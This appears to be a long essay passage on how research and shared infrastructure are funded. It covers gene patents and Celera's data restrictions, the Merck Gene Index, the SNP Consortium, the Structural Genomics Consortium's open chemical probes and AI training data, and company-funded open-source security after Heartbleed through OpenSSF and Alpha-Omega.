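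Sampat and Williams's other method uses the fact that some patent examiners grant patents much more readily than others. Supervisors often assign applications without regard to merit, for example by the last digit of the application number, so whether an applicant gets a lenient examiner is partly luck. Sampat and Williams measured examiners' leniency from about 14,000 applications claiming non-human DNA. An application whose examiner had a grant rate 10 percentage points higher was 8.8 percentage points more likely to be granted. They then asked whether genes whose applications had gone to lenient examiners attracted less research.

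These results support their conclusion less well. All the estimates are negative, and those for papers and trials differ significantly from zero. Sampat and Williams call them small because the logarithmic estimates correspond to changes of a few percent. But those percentages are hard to interpret, because most genes had no trials and they added one to every count before taking logarithms. A patent lowered the share of genes with any trial by an estimated 2.9 percentage points, compared with an average share of only 5%. That would be a big loss, although the estimate is imprecise.

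The comparison of successful and failed applications may also understate the harm. It includes only patents from applications filed after November 2000, while 7,975 genes appear in granted patents of any date. More than 3,000 genes therefore had only patents from earlier applications, and some of these genes may have been counted as unpatented. Gene patents probably did less harm than Celera's contracts, but the evidence for "no important effect" comes mainly from one of the two methods.

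### Why patents and contracts might differ

Sampat and Williams think the most likely reason is disclosure. Patent applicants had to reveal their sequences, which then appeared in GenBank and similar free databases whether or not the patent was granted. Celera's ban on redistribution kept its sequences out of those databases. Scientists could come across a patented gene during ordinary work and start studying it, but they had to go to Celera and accept its terms to see a Celera sequence.

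They describe this as plausible but did not test it directly. They cite some indirect support from Galasso and Schankerman, who studied patents that courts had struck down. Striking down a patent removes the need for a licence but does not change what the patent disclosed, and in drugs and medicine it did not lead to more follow-on patents.

Licensing may also have worked better for patents than for Celera's data. The patent's owner ran the clinical trial in only 0.1% of cases, so if the patents were as broad as officials claimed, nearly everyone else running a trial needed permission. Research continued, which suggests they could get it, but companies rarely publish the licences that would confirm this. The patents may equally have been narrower than people feared. Very few gene patents reached a court, so nobody knows how broad they were. The drug company Bristol Myers reported dropping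 research on more than fifty cancer-related proteins because of gene patents, but it said this while announcing a deal for a method that let it use such proteins without infringing.

Research on engineered mice complicates the disclosure explanation. DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for altering mouse genes. Academics had to buy an expensive licence and report to the company every year, until agreements between NIH and DuPont in 1998 and 1999 replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) tracked citations to the papers that had introduced 2,171 mice, and compared the mice covered by the agreements with knock-out mice, which were made by a technique the agreements did not affect.

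Research on the newly accessible mice increased, by 20 to 40% in an early version of the study that Williams cites, and became more varied. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), most of the extra citations came from researchers who were new to these mice, and the citing papers contained more keywords that no earlier work on the same mouse had used. The high entry price had mainly deterred people with untested ideas, since laboratories that already had a licence could carry on as before.

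DuPont's techniques were patented and published, so disclosure alone did not protect research from DuPont's terms. The knock-out technique was also patented, but its owner did not enforce the patent against academics. The most important factor may be how much a researcher has to do before starting work. Researchers could use a patented gene in GenBank without doing anything first, but they needed an agreement to use Celera's data and a licence to use DuPont's mice. This explanation would fit all of these findings, but it is also a conjecture.

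### What Williams leaves out

Williams measured the effect of Celera's restrictions, but not the overall effect of Celera's involvement. If the prospect of exclusive rights led the company to sequence the genome, and competition got the genome finished sooner, then research on every gene could start earlier. She says this gain might outweigh the harm from the restrictions.

Her figures suggest that a small speedup would offset this loss. Suppose each year under Celera's terms set research on a gene back by one year. Celera held 1,047 genes for about a year and 635 for about two, so the total loss is roughly 2,300 gene-years. Speeding up research on all 27,882 genes by one month would make up for it. This estimate is crude, because some genes were public before Celera existed and the genes it held were probably less valuable than average. But if Celera caused even a few months of the public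 project's two-year acceleration, the world probably benefited overall.

Her estimates also don't measure how many of the scientists who avoided Celera's genes studied other genes instead. If some did, total research fell by less than the estimates imply. The restrictions would still have done harm if they pushed these scientists towards less useful projects, but the harm would be smaller and much harder to measure.

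### Paying to lift the restrictions

Williams suggests that, since Celera had already sequenced the genes, a lump sum might have been a better reward than exclusive rights. She gives patent buyouts as an example. In 1839, the French government bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and put it in the public domain.

The hard part is setting the price, because the owner has every reason to exaggerate. Kremer, in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed holding an auction:

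1. Companies bid for the patent, and the government uses the bids to estimate what it is worth to a private owner.
2. The government offers the owner that amount multiplied by a fixed markup, because inventions are usually worth more to society than their owners can collect. An earlier version, *Patent Buy-Outs*, puts the markup at "perhaps two".
3. If the owner accepts, the patent usually enters the public domain. Occasionally the highest bidder gets it instead, so that companies have a reason to bid seriously.

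If the bids pointed to a value of $50 million, for instance, the owner would receive about $100 million.

Celera held contracts rather than patents, but a funder could have auctioned the rights to its data in much the same way. The price should have been modest by 2001, since only about two years of exclusivity remained. If Celera had agreed, researchers would have had the 1,682 genes immediately. But if companies know that a funder buys data, they have a reason to hurry to obtain and restrict whatever a public project is about to release.

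NIH's deal with DuPont achieved part of this without buying the patents. The *OncoMouse® Agreement* opened the Onco technology to research that NIH conducted or supported, while DuPont kept its right to profit from commercial uses. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the number of new mice created with either technique afterwards, so easier access does not seem to have discouraged the scientists who made them.

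## How rival drug companies came to pay for shared data

NIH negotiated with DuPont for access to the company's mice. In 1994 the drug company Merck, faced with a restricted gene database, instead paid a university to build a free one with much the same contents. Groups of competing drug companies later paid jointly for free data, first for a map of human genetic variation and then for protein structures, even though rivals who had contributed nothing got the results on the same day.

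### Merck pays for a free gene database

In the early 1990s the fastest way to discover human genes was to read only a small part of each one. A laboratory collected mRNA from human tissue, copied it into DNA, and sequenced a few hundred bases from the end of each copy. Scientists call these partial sequences expressed sequence tags, or ESTs. An EST is usually enough to recognise a gene and help recover the rest of it later.

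Before founding Celera, Venter ran The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), a nonprofit that worked with the company Human Genome Sciences. By September 1994 the partners had read parts of more than 300,000 DNA copies, and the company had filed for patents on more than 70 complete genes, its chief executive told BioWorld. The drug company SmithKline Beecham had agreed to pay up to $125 million for rights to develop genes that Human Genome Sciences discovered.

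TIGR was willing to let other researchers use its database, but Hoke reports in *Misguided Expectations?* that the proposed terms excluded anyone who worked in industry. The terms also included rights to preview papers on any discoveries and to keep control of patents, which worried academics.

Merck responded by paying Washington University in St. Louis to produce a largely duplicate set of ESTs, the Merck Gene Index. Merck said only that the project cost "several million" dollars. Outsiders guessed as much as $10 million, more than any American genome centre received in a year but less than a tenth of what SmithKline might pay.

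The university sent its sequences straight to public databases, and nobody, including Merck, had advance access. The Bermuda Principles later set a similar rule for the Human Genome Project. By early 1996 the university had supplied more than 220,000 sequences, over 75% of the human ESTs in the main public collection, according to Human Genome News' *Collaborations Multiply Research, Commercial Benefits* (1996). Use of that collection rose by more than 1,000% in the months after the first release. Later that year BioWorld put the total at 366,592 sequences from 50,605 genes. That is nearly twice Williams's count of human genes, probably because different pieces of the same gene were often counted as separate genes.

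One analyst told BioWorld that Merck's motive was "really hard to fathom". Eisenberg (2000) suggests two motives in *Genomics in the public domain*. Merck earned its money from drugs, so it gained from anything that sped up the basic biology behind them. If the sequences were free, academics would do much of that biology with public money. Merck's spokesman said much the same.

Eisenberg also suggests that Merck may have wanted the data published to limit what companies ahead of it could patent. Earlier publications, or prior art, count against later patent claims, so a company that is losing a race can try to limit the leader's patents by publishing what it has. Merck was about two years behind SmithKline and Pfizer, which subscribed to Incyte's private database, and an Incyte executive thought Merck wanted to "play the role of spoiler". Eisenberg observes that companies that were behind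 in DNA sequencing praised the public domain more often than the leaders did. By 2000, however, she thought it unlikely that Merck's gene fragments would block patents on the full genes.

Both motives probably played a part, and both suggest the same kind of corporate funder, a company that sells something other than the data and fears that a competitor will control them. Shares in Human Genome Sciences fell by about 8% the day Merck announced the project. That was a fairly mild reaction to a free competitor, though investors may have doubted that Merck could catch up.

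### Ten rivals share a map

Any two people's DNA is about 99.9% the same, which leaves around three million differences. A place where people commonly differ by a single base is called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP (pronounced "snip"). With a map of SNPs, researchers can look for variants that are more common in people who have a disease or who react badly to a drug.

Glaxo estimated that a first map of 150,000 SNPs would cost it about $250 million. This was a large part of the research budget even for a company of its size, and Morgan points out that every other drug company would have needed a map too. In April 1999, ten drug companies agreed to make one together with the Wellcome Trust. According to Russo, in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, their SNP Consortium planned to find 300,000 SNPs for about $45 million, of which Wellcome offered $14 million to help attract the companies.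 If the ten had split the rest equally, each would have paid about $3 million. IBM also joined, as did Motorola, which wanted to put SNPs on chips for genetic testing.

This explains why the companies shared the cost, but not why they published the map. One reason was antitrust law. Competitors who produce information together and share it only among themselves risk prosecution or lawsuits, particularly in the United States. Publishing the map avoided that risk. Eisenberg adds that the companies expected to need regulators' approval for drugs that work only in patients with certain genes. They thought regulators would be more likely to trust a genetic test if any scientist could check the markers it used.

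The consortium spent $44 million and mapped far more SNPs than it had planned. Morgan gives the total as 1.25 million in one place and "close to 1.5 million" in another. Even at the lower total, each SNP cost about $35, compared with nearly $1,700 in Glaxo's estimate.

Sharing can't explain most of that difference. Splitting a bill among ten companies reduces what each pays to a tenth, but it doesn't change the cost of finding each SNP. Sequencing was becoming cheaper, and the public draft of the genome, released during the consortium's work, probably made SNPs much easier to place. Glaxo may also have overestimated the cost. The better evidence that sharing was worthwhile is that each company got, for a few million dollars, a map it would otherwise have had to make or buy.

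### Filing patents so that nobody else could

The companies worried that somebody would download their SNPs, patent them and sell them back. Morgan says the executives did not want to explain to their boards why they were paying twice. Publishing each SNP immediately would have created prior art against later patents, but the consortium wanted to check the SNP and find its position first. That took months, during which another company might discover the same SNP and file a patent application first.

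The lawyers solved this with a device in American patent law called a statutory invention registration:

1. The consortium filed a patent application on newly found SNPs, which fixed the date of the discovery.
2. Its laboratories checked the SNPs and mapped them, which took about three months.
3. It put the mapped SNPs on the web, in quarterly batches, for members and the public at exactly the same time.
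4. It converted the application into a registration, giving up its right to a patent. The patent office published the registration without examining it, and it counted as prior art from the original filing date.

Any patent application for the same SNP filed after step 1 would therefore fail, even if the consortium had not yet published anything. This strategy is called protective or defensive patenting.

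Eisenberg explains that the consortium delayed publishing its results because early publication could help competitors get patents. If a university publishes half of a gene and a company privately holds the other half, the company can combine them and patent the whole gene, which it could not have done alone. The delay kept the consortium's early results from such competitors and left them unsure which SNPs were still worth patenting.

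Because of the delay, anyone who needed a SNP urgently had to go to a private collection or wait. The Human Genome Project had made the opposite choice, and Eisenberg thinks the drawback was that it helped Celera. Morgan says the consortium's plan worked but took a long time to agree because it involved lawyers from Wellcome and every company, as well as expensive outside lawyers.

### From genetic markers to protein structures

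Drug companies were also duplicating each other's work on protein structures. Rob Cooke and others at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which Glaxo had become after a merger, proposed that the companies pool their money to solve the structures each was working on separately. Wellcome was helping to build a synchrotron, a machine whose intense X-rays reveal the shape of a crystallised protein, and wanted researchers nearby to use it. GSK and Wellcome founded the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) in 2003, on the model of the SNP Consortium. Aled Edwards, the SGC's chief executive, gives this account in *A conversation with Aled Edwards* (Donner, 2014).

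GSK, Wellcome and Canadian funders started the SGC with $95 million and laboratories in Oxford and Toronto. By 2014 it had grown from six founding organisations to 13 members, nine of them drug companies. One later funding round raised $48.9 million and brought in Eli Lilly and Pfizer, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery*. Companies also let the SGC use their chemical compound collections, screening facilities and chemists' expertise, according to SCI's *Affordable drugs, faster*.

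Membership has changed a lot since then. The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC)'s list of funders from around 2023 includes Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Bristol Myers Squibb, Genentech, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Pfizer and Takeda, alongside Genome Canada and a European Union programme. GSK and Wellcome, two of the founders, are not on it. The SGC has therefore lasted more than twenty years without depending on any one company or charity, but it has had to keep finding new funders.

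Edwards described raising public money as "a humongous challenge". Governments asked why they were needed if industry saw value in the work, while companies asked why they should fund basic science. He thought the SGC needed both kinds of funder because many academics would refuse to work with a project funded only by drug companies, and without the companies its scientists would be tempted to slow down and work on whatever interested them most.

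The SGC is also run more like a company than like most academic consortia. It hires its own scientists to meet targets agreed with the funders for each four- or five-year cycle, and Edwards said people who miss their targets lose their jobs.

### What members get for their money

SGC members get no early access or exclusive rights. The SGC publishes each structure for everyone, so a company that refuses to join can use it just as freely. Some companies objected that they would be subsidising their competitors, and Edwards admitted there was "some truth" in this.

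He argued that a company could spend a dollar on its own research and get a dollar's worth, or spend it at the SGC and get ten dollars' worth or more. This is mostly what you would expect from sharing costs among a dozen organisations. It's a good reason to join the SGC instead of doing the same work alone, but it doesn't solve the free-rider problem, so a member needs some other reason to pay.

The main benefit of funding the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) is a say in which proteins it studies. In its first phase, the SGC had to solve 350 protein structures from a list its funders provided. A company with an unusual interest in a protein could not count on anyone else to choose it, so waiting for others to pay was risky. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) still offers new partners the chance to "influence and govern" its direction and to work with its scientists on their priority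 projects.

Members of the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) may also learn things that it doesn't publish. The SGC's *Impact* page claims that the organisations that helped it create research compounds were the most successful at turning them into drug candidates, thanks to "tacit knowledge, expertise, and relationships". If so, members have an advantage despite simultaneous release. However, the SGC has a reason to tell potential members this, and companies probably help with compounds for proteins that they already plan to pursue, which could also explain their success.

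Edwards recalled academics also objecting to letting companies choose the proteins, complaining that the SGC was "doing industry's business with the public purse". They had good reason, because Cooke had originally wanted to pool the structures that companies were already working on. Public money spent on those structures partly replaced private spending, though the public still gained something, since companies might have kept them secret.

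The objection applies less to later work. By 2014 the SGC spent most of its time on proteins that ordinary research grants neglected, reasoning that popular proteins already had plenty of funding. *The SGC beyond structural genomics* (Bradley, Echalier and colleagues, 2017) describes a Wellcome-funded programme in which outside geneticists and disease experts nominated proteins. Four networks of specialists, one for each disease area, ranked the nominations, and a separate group decided each year which finished packages of data and materials to approve. The companies' influence therefore depends on the programme. It seems they must be given some influence in return for their money, as it is hard to see what else would persuade them to pay for something they could have for free.

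### From structures to chemical probes

A protein's structure shows chemists where a drug might fit, but not whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Researchers can test this with a chemical probe, a small molecule that acts on one protein, usually by blocking it, and see what changes in the cell. They can also delete the protein's gene, but that normally removes the whole protein permanently. A probe acts more like a drug, because it can block one part of the protein at a chosen dose and later wear off.

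A probe that also blocks other proteins is worse than none, because it can lead researchers to attribute its effects to the wrong protein. The SGC therefore requires its probes to be potent, to work inside cells and to have little effect on other proteins. It also tries to supply a control compound, which has nearly the same structure but doesn't act on the target. If the probe and the control have the same effect on a cell, the target protein probably isn't the cause.

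By 2004 the SGC wanted to make molecules that block proteins, but its funders were paying only for structures. It argued that it needed a collection of small molecules for this work too, because proteins crystallise more readily when a small molecule holds them steady. This gave it a start in chemistry. In 2009 GSK proposed designing probes for epigenetic proteins, which help control which genes a cell uses, and giving the probes to everyone. Edwards called GSK's decision to join in "an enormous inflection point".

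The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) does not patent its probes or anything else it makes, and the same rule covers work its scientists do with companies. Unlike the SNP Consortium, it does not make protective patent filings. Edwards argued that the rule saves time as well as legal fees, because it lets the SGC avoid universities' technology transfer offices, which negotiate over patents and the exchange of materials. By 2014 the SGC was collaborating with more than 300 groups.

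Some evidence suggests that removing this paperwork matters. *Donated chemical probes for open science*, by Müller, Ackloo and colleagues, cites earlier work on one family of proteins, nuclear hormone receptors, which found that any legal restriction on a compound significantly reduced its later use in published research. This fits what Murray and colleagues found with DuPont's mice. But many of the probes paper's authors work for the SGC or its member companies, and the compounds that companies restrict may differ in other ways from the ones they give away.

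The no-patent rule stops applying when a company starts developing a drug. A 2010 slide from the Structural Genomics Consortium lists probes, screening and the first tests in cells as open research. The company then does its own screening, improves the molecule, tests it for toxicity and runs clinical trials. It can patent the resulting drug, so the public may help pay for the early research and later pay a monopoly price for the medicine.

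The SGC never promised to prevent this, and drug companies would have little reason to fund it if it did. *Ideation and implementation of an open science drug discovery business model* describes M4K Pharma, a more ambitious plan to extend the open approach through clinical trials and regulatory approval to the drug's use by health systems. Researchers would also share failed trials, so that others wouldn't repeat them and expose more patients to the same risk. The SGC's narrower approach has a long record, but extending it that far is still a hypothesis.

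Companies have also given the SGC probes they had made for their own use. Seven companies, including Bayer, Pfizer and Takeda, agreed to donate ten each. Müller and colleagues value the 70 probes at €140 million at least, based on a cost of €2 million to make each one from scratch. The companies had already spent that money, and they considered their own intellectual property when choosing what to donate, so the gift cost them much less. It was still useful to researchers, who would have had to sign a restrictive contract to get many of these compounds.

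### Output and cost

The SGC exceeded its first two goals for protein structures. Later counts are harder to compare because *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, a review of several partnerships, gives a lower total for 2013 than the SGC had announced in its earlier funding round.

| Period or date | Protein structures | Chemical probes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
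| 2003 to mid-2007 | 465 (target 350) | none reported | Donner |
| 2007 to 2011 | 692 more (target 650) | none reported | Donner |
| 2013 | 1,195 in total | 17, including other compound tools | *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships* |
| May 2014 | structures for over 1,500 proteins | none reported | Donner |
| About 2023 | over 4,000 | about 200 | Structural Genomics Consortium |
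| June 2026 | over 4,000 | over 200, plus over 140 donated | Structural Genomics Consortium |

Some of these figures probably count proteins, while others count deposits in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures. Scientists often deposit several structures of the same protein, for example with different molecules attached. As far as the rounded figures show, the total has hardly changed since 2023 because the SGC has turned to other work.

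Estimates of the SGC's share of all known human protein structures also vary. *20 Years of The Structural Genomics Consortium* (Harding, 2023) puts it at 15%, while the SGC's document from about the same time gives 10%. Donner's article says the 1,500 proteins are 15% of all human proteins, but this must be a mistake, since there are well over 20,000 human genes. The SGC's share of new structures was higher in its early years. *SGC* (Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues, 2009) says the consortium contributed 20.5% of the novel structures that the Protein Data Bank released in 2008.

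Dividing the initial $95 million by the 465 structures gives about $200,000 each. This is a rough guide, because the money also paid to equip empty laboratories and train new teams. Later structures may have cost less, although the SGC also took on harder proteins, such as those in the cell's outer membrane.

A chemical probe costs about ten times as much. Edwards said in 2014 that each one cost more than $2 million. Müller and colleagues give €2 million and one to two years of work, but they cite the interview with Edwards, so this isn't an independent estimate. They say the figures match the experience of many chemists in drug companies.

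### The RAND evaluation

In 2014 two policy research bodies, RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance, evaluated the SGC. The SGC commissioned the work, although *The Structural Genomics Consortium* (Jones, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2014) describes the evaluation as independent. The evaluators used several methods and consulted funders, scientists and others with a stake in the SGC. They aimed to judge the merits of open access and see where the SGC fitted among other partnerships in drug discovery.

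RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium* concludes that the consortium is a viable model that appeals to investors, partly because they see it as more efficient than ordinary public or commercial research. Investors valued the reliability of its results, and many used the consortium to reduce the risk of entering new areas of science. A clear majority of interviewees welcomed open access. Besides scientific expertise, the strength they mentioned most often was collaboration between universities and companies.

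These findings explain quite well why members pay. They are much weaker evidence that openness produces more or better science, because they are mostly the opinions of people who had already chosen to work with or fund the SGC. None is a comparison of the SGC's results with those of a similar group of scientists who patented their work. Edwards himself said there were "no good measures" for comparing its productivity with that of other partnerships. He thought that a dozen top scientists with the same money would also have published good papers.

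A proper comparison would be difficult, because the SGC differs from most laboratories in having industrial partners, fixed targets and stable funding as well as a ban on patents. Any of these could explain its productivity. Williams could compare genes that differed mainly in who had sequenced them, but nobody assigned proteins to the SGC even roughly at random.

### How JQ1 led to company drug programmes

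The best-known SGC probe is JQ1, which blocks a protein called BRD4. BRD4 contains bromodomains, parts that recognise chemical marks on the proteins DNA winds around. Lee (2015), who worked at the SGC, tells JQ1's history in *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug Discovery*. On advice from GSK's scientists, the SGC and its collaborators studied BRD4's role in NUT midline carcinoma, a rare and incurable cancer. Within 11 months they had designed and made JQ1 and shown that it caused patients' cancer cells to mature or die.

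They then distributed JQ1 to other laboratories. GSK and Pfizer also released their own bromodomain probes, I-BET and PFI-1. Within half a year, researchers using these compounds had linked bromodomains to leukaemia, multiple myeloma, heart enlargement, septic shock and HIV infection. A single company would probably not have tested so many diseases at once, and each laboratory paid for its own experiments.

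In April 2012, 16 months after the main JQ1 paper, GSK registered the first clinical trial of a drug aimed at bromodomains. Lee lists twelve such trials by March 2015.

| Company | Drug | First trial registered | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | GSK525762 | April 2012 | 1 |
| OncoEthix | OTX015 | October 2012 | 4 |
| Constellation | CPI-0610 | September 2013 | 3 |
| Tensha | TEN-010 | November 2013 | 2 |
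| Bayer | BAY 1238097 | February 2015 | 1 |
| AbbVie | ABBV-075 | March 2015 | 1 |

Each company tested its own molecule, so the open probe did not stop them from competing over drugs. GSK, Bayer and AbbVie were funding the SGC at the time, but nine of the twelve trials belonged to three small companies that were not on its list of funders. This is good evidence that outsiders could use open results as well as members could. It also casts some doubt on the SGC's later claim that its partners did best, at least for this group of proteins.

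Lee credits JQ1 and the other probes for GSK's trial, but 16 months is very little time to invent a drug and prepare it for patients. GSK had supplied some of the original ideas and had its own bromodomain compound, so its programme was probably under way before the JQ1 paper appeared. The small companies are stronger evidence of JQ1's influence, although Lee doesn't show when they started or whether they would have gone ahead without it. Ten of the twelve trials were in phase 1, which mainly tests safety and dose, and the other two combined phases 1 and 2. The trials show that companies were willing to spend money, but it was too early to know whether the drugs would help patients.

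JQ1 also isn't typical. Lee notes that scientists paid far more attention to the earliest open probes than to later ones. He attributes this to researchers' dislike of risk. If he is right, giving researchers a tool for a neglected protein doesn't guarantee that they will study it.

The SGC's *Impact* page has since made broader claims. It reports that the SGC has distributed more than 50,000 samples of its probes, that more than 13,000 publications have used them, and that discoveries made with them "directly inspired" more than 85 clinical trials. The document from around 2023 gives the same figure but includes late-stage preclinical programmes, which have not yet reached patients, so the number of trials may be lower. As with JQ1, nobody knows how many would have happened anyway.

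### Target 2035 and open data for machine learning

The SGC now leads Target 2035, an international effort to develop a probe or similar molecule for nearly every human protein by 2035. Its stated goal is sometimes "every" protein and sometimes "most". At $2 million each, probes for just 10,000 proteins would cost $20 billion. EUbOPEN, an earlier Target 2035 project that finished in October 2025, produced about 200 probes, according to ChEMBL (2026), a public database of drug-like molecules. Even several more projects of that size would cover only a small fraction of human proteins.

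To develop a probe, chemists first have to find a "hit", which is any molecule that binds to the protein (a ligand), and then improve it. They now find hits by testing large numbers of molecules in the laboratory. The SGC hopes to make this step much cheaper with AI. A computer model that could predict hits would save most of the laboratory work, but it would need far more training data than anyone has made public. *Protein-ligand data at scale to support machine learning* (2025) sets out the plan for producing these data.

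One of the two main methods uses DNA-encoded libraries, which work as follows:

1. Chemists attach a different piece of DNA to each molecule in a very large collection, as a barcode.
2. They mix the whole collection with one protein and wash away the molecules that don't stick to it.
3. They sequence the barcodes that remain, which identifies the molecules that bound.

The other method, affinity selection mass spectrometry, also separates molecules that stick to the protein from those that don't, but it identifies them by their mass.

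Both methods can produce false positives, for example when a molecule sticks to almost anything. To identify such molecules, the SGC's partners will test the same DNA-encoded library against every protein, potentially thousands in all. They will also publish negative results, because a model has to learn both which molecules bind and which don't. According to ChEMBL, this will be the first time anyone has released the raw results of such screens for machine learning.

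Much of the work happens in LIGAND-AI, a project that Pfizer leads with the SGC. It runs from 2025 to 2030 (Dellamonica, 2026). It has 18 partners in nine countries and a budget of more than €60 million over five years, according to Abcam (2026), a biotechnology company and one of the partners. The money comes through the Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and health companies. The budget would pay for only about 30 probes at the old price, so the project's value depends almost entirely on whether its data make later probes cheaper.

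The SGC stores the data on AIRCHECK, an open platform that it calls a "Protein Data Bank for ligands". The comparison is ambitious, because Google DeepMind used the Protein Data Bank's structures to train AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures.

Target 2035 also has a version of the old bargain over which proteins to study, open to scientists who can't afford membership. A laboratory can contribute a purified protein instead of money, and the project will screen it and return any confirmed hits. In exchange, the laboratory lets the project publish the screening data, which everyone else can use as training data.

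In April 2026 the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) expanded its leadership to move Target 2035 from pilot projects to a larger second phase. Corporate money is still coming in, and the University of Toronto (2026) reports about $50 million in industry funding for AI-driven drug discovery involving the SGC's partners. The 2035 deadline looks very hard to meet, because LIGAND-AI alone runs until 2030 and a hit still needs a lot of chemistry before it becomes a probe. The SGC and its partners plan open competitions in which researchers predict which molecules will bind to a protein and laboratories test the predictions. The results should show fairly soon whether the models work on proteins that were not in their training data.

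## Paying to secure shared software through OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega

Unlike the Structural Genomics Consortium, OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega pay to maintain free software that companies already use in their products. They have little reason to fear deterring private research, but they have to persuade companies to help pay for software they can use for free.

An open-source project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, publish new versions, and respond to bug reports. Some bugs are vulnerabilities, which attackers can use to steal data or take control of a computer. In a security audit, outside specialists examine the software and try to break into it, so the maintainers can fix weaknesses before criminals find them.

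Many important projects have very few maintainers. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a review of 23 critical projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. Paul Eggert, who teaches at UCLA, is not paid for maintaining the time-zone file that Linux systems rely on. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained a widely used library for reading XML files, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income.

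### Heartbleed and the first joint fund

OpenSSL encrypts traffic between computers, and in 2014 a large share of the world's websites used it. One feature let a computer test whether a connection was still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL failed to check. An attacker could send a single letter, claim that it was about 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site. Researchers disclosed the flaw, known as Heartbleed, in April 2014, two years after it first appeared in a released version of OpenSSL.

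OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus fees for contract work. Some of the richest companies in the world depended on it. Each would have gained from a second developer, but each could leave the hiring to the others, as Bob and Sally did with the radio station. The companies' problem was harder to notice than a missing radio station, because OpenSSL seemed to work perfectly well until the flaw became public.

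Later that month the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and other companies each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. Some of the money paid for developers to work on OpenSSL full-time. The companies could easily have afforded this before Heartbleed, but it took a very public failure to get them to agree to pay.

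In 2020 OpenSSF took over this work with a wider membership. Alpha-Omega followed in February 2022, two months after another emergency, a critical flaw called Log4Shell in a logging library that millions of servers used. OpenSSF mostly produces standards, training and shared tools, while Alpha-Omega gives grants.

### Who pays, and why

Alpha-Omega began with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, joined them, and the three companies were still funding the grants in 2024. All three run enormous amounts of open-source software and sell services built on it. Their funding is only loosely philanthropic, because it helps secure software they depend on, though other users benefit too.

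The companies also help decide where the money goes. According to Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report*, the four-person leadership team had one employee each from Microsoft, Google and AWS, plus a co-founder who had worked at both Google and Microsoft. Members of the Structural Genomics Consortium get a similar say in return for their money.

These companies pay in large part because they are big. If the radio station had been worth 200 to Sally alone, she would have paid the full 150 and let Bob listen for free. Likewise, a company that runs millions of servers can gain enough from a safer Linux to pay for some of the work itself. But it has no reason to pay for work that mainly benefits others, so such funding will tend to stop well short of what is best for everyone.

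A public funder doesn't need to benefit in the same way. The German government funds the Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund and supports the general maintenance of basic open-source software as well as its security. By the end of 2024 it had committed more than €20 million, about as much as Alpha-Omega, which is backed by several of the world's largest technology companies, had given in total by March 2026. The two support some of the same organisations, and OpenSSF cites the Sovereign Tech Fund's investments as evidence that Alpha-Omega's grantees were finding other funding.

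Charitable foundations have a smaller role. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes a similar fund whose sponsors include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, but most of the others are companies such as Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe.

### What a grant buys

Alpha-Omega looks for important projects that could improve quickly with funding. It doesn't try to rank them precisely, reasoning that nobody can say whether Python matters more than Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. It prefers organisations that can hire and manage their own security staff, and lets them work independently as long as they report back.

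Much of the money pays for security engineers at software foundations, which are nonprofits that support a programming language or a family of projects. The programming language Rust had relied on three part-time volunteers who could only respond to problems as they arose. The grants let its foundation hire two full-time engineers. Alpha-Omega also funded Seth Larson's work at the Python Software Foundation, where he secured the process for releasing new versions of Python and wrote guides that other projects used. Alpha-Omega considers staffing its most effective kind of grant, provided the project finds the right person.

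Other grants make releases safer. Most programmers download packages from a registry, so an attacker who tampers with a popular package can reach many computers. With Alpha-Omega's money, the security firm Trail of Bits added signed records to every package in the official index of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. Users can check these records to see where a package came from.

A $137,500 grant to the FreeBSD project shows how an audit works. FreeBSD is an operating system, and part of it, bhyve, lets one physical computer run several virtual ones. Each virtual computer is supposed to be sealed off from the rest, because different people may be using them. The project's foundation administered the grant as follows:

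1. In June 2024 it launched an audit of bhyve and of Capsicum, which limits what a program can do if an attacker takes it over.
2. The security firm Synacktiv examined both. It found ways to break out of a virtual computer in bhyve and attack the machine running it. Capsicum's protections held up well, although Synacktiv also found a critical flaw in the core of the operating system.
3. FreeBSD's security team worked on fixes and issued public warnings so that users would install them.
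4. The foundation published the findings, and a second audit looked at how FreeBSD's developers write and check code, to prevent similar mistakes.

This is a good result for the price. Specialists found serious flaws that FreeBSD's developers had missed, and every user can get the repaired version for free. But an audit covers only the code that exists at the time, and the project keeps changing, so Alpha-Omega sees audits partly as a way to get a project into the habit of working on security.

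Alpha-Omega also supports Rustls, a replacement for OpenSSL written in Rust. Rust is designed to prevent programs from reading memory they shouldn't, which is the kind of mistake that caused Heartbleed. If websites adopted Rustls, such flaws would largely disappear from their encryption software, but Rustls first has to match OpenSSL's speed and features.

### What the annual reports count

Alpha-Omega's grants have grown steadily:

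| Year | Grants | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | from a founding gift of $5 million | Node.js, Eclipse, Python and Rust |
| 2023 | over $2.8 million | eight organisations |
| 2024 | nearly $4.5 million | includes security staff at ten organisations |
| 2025 | $5.8 million | 14 projects |

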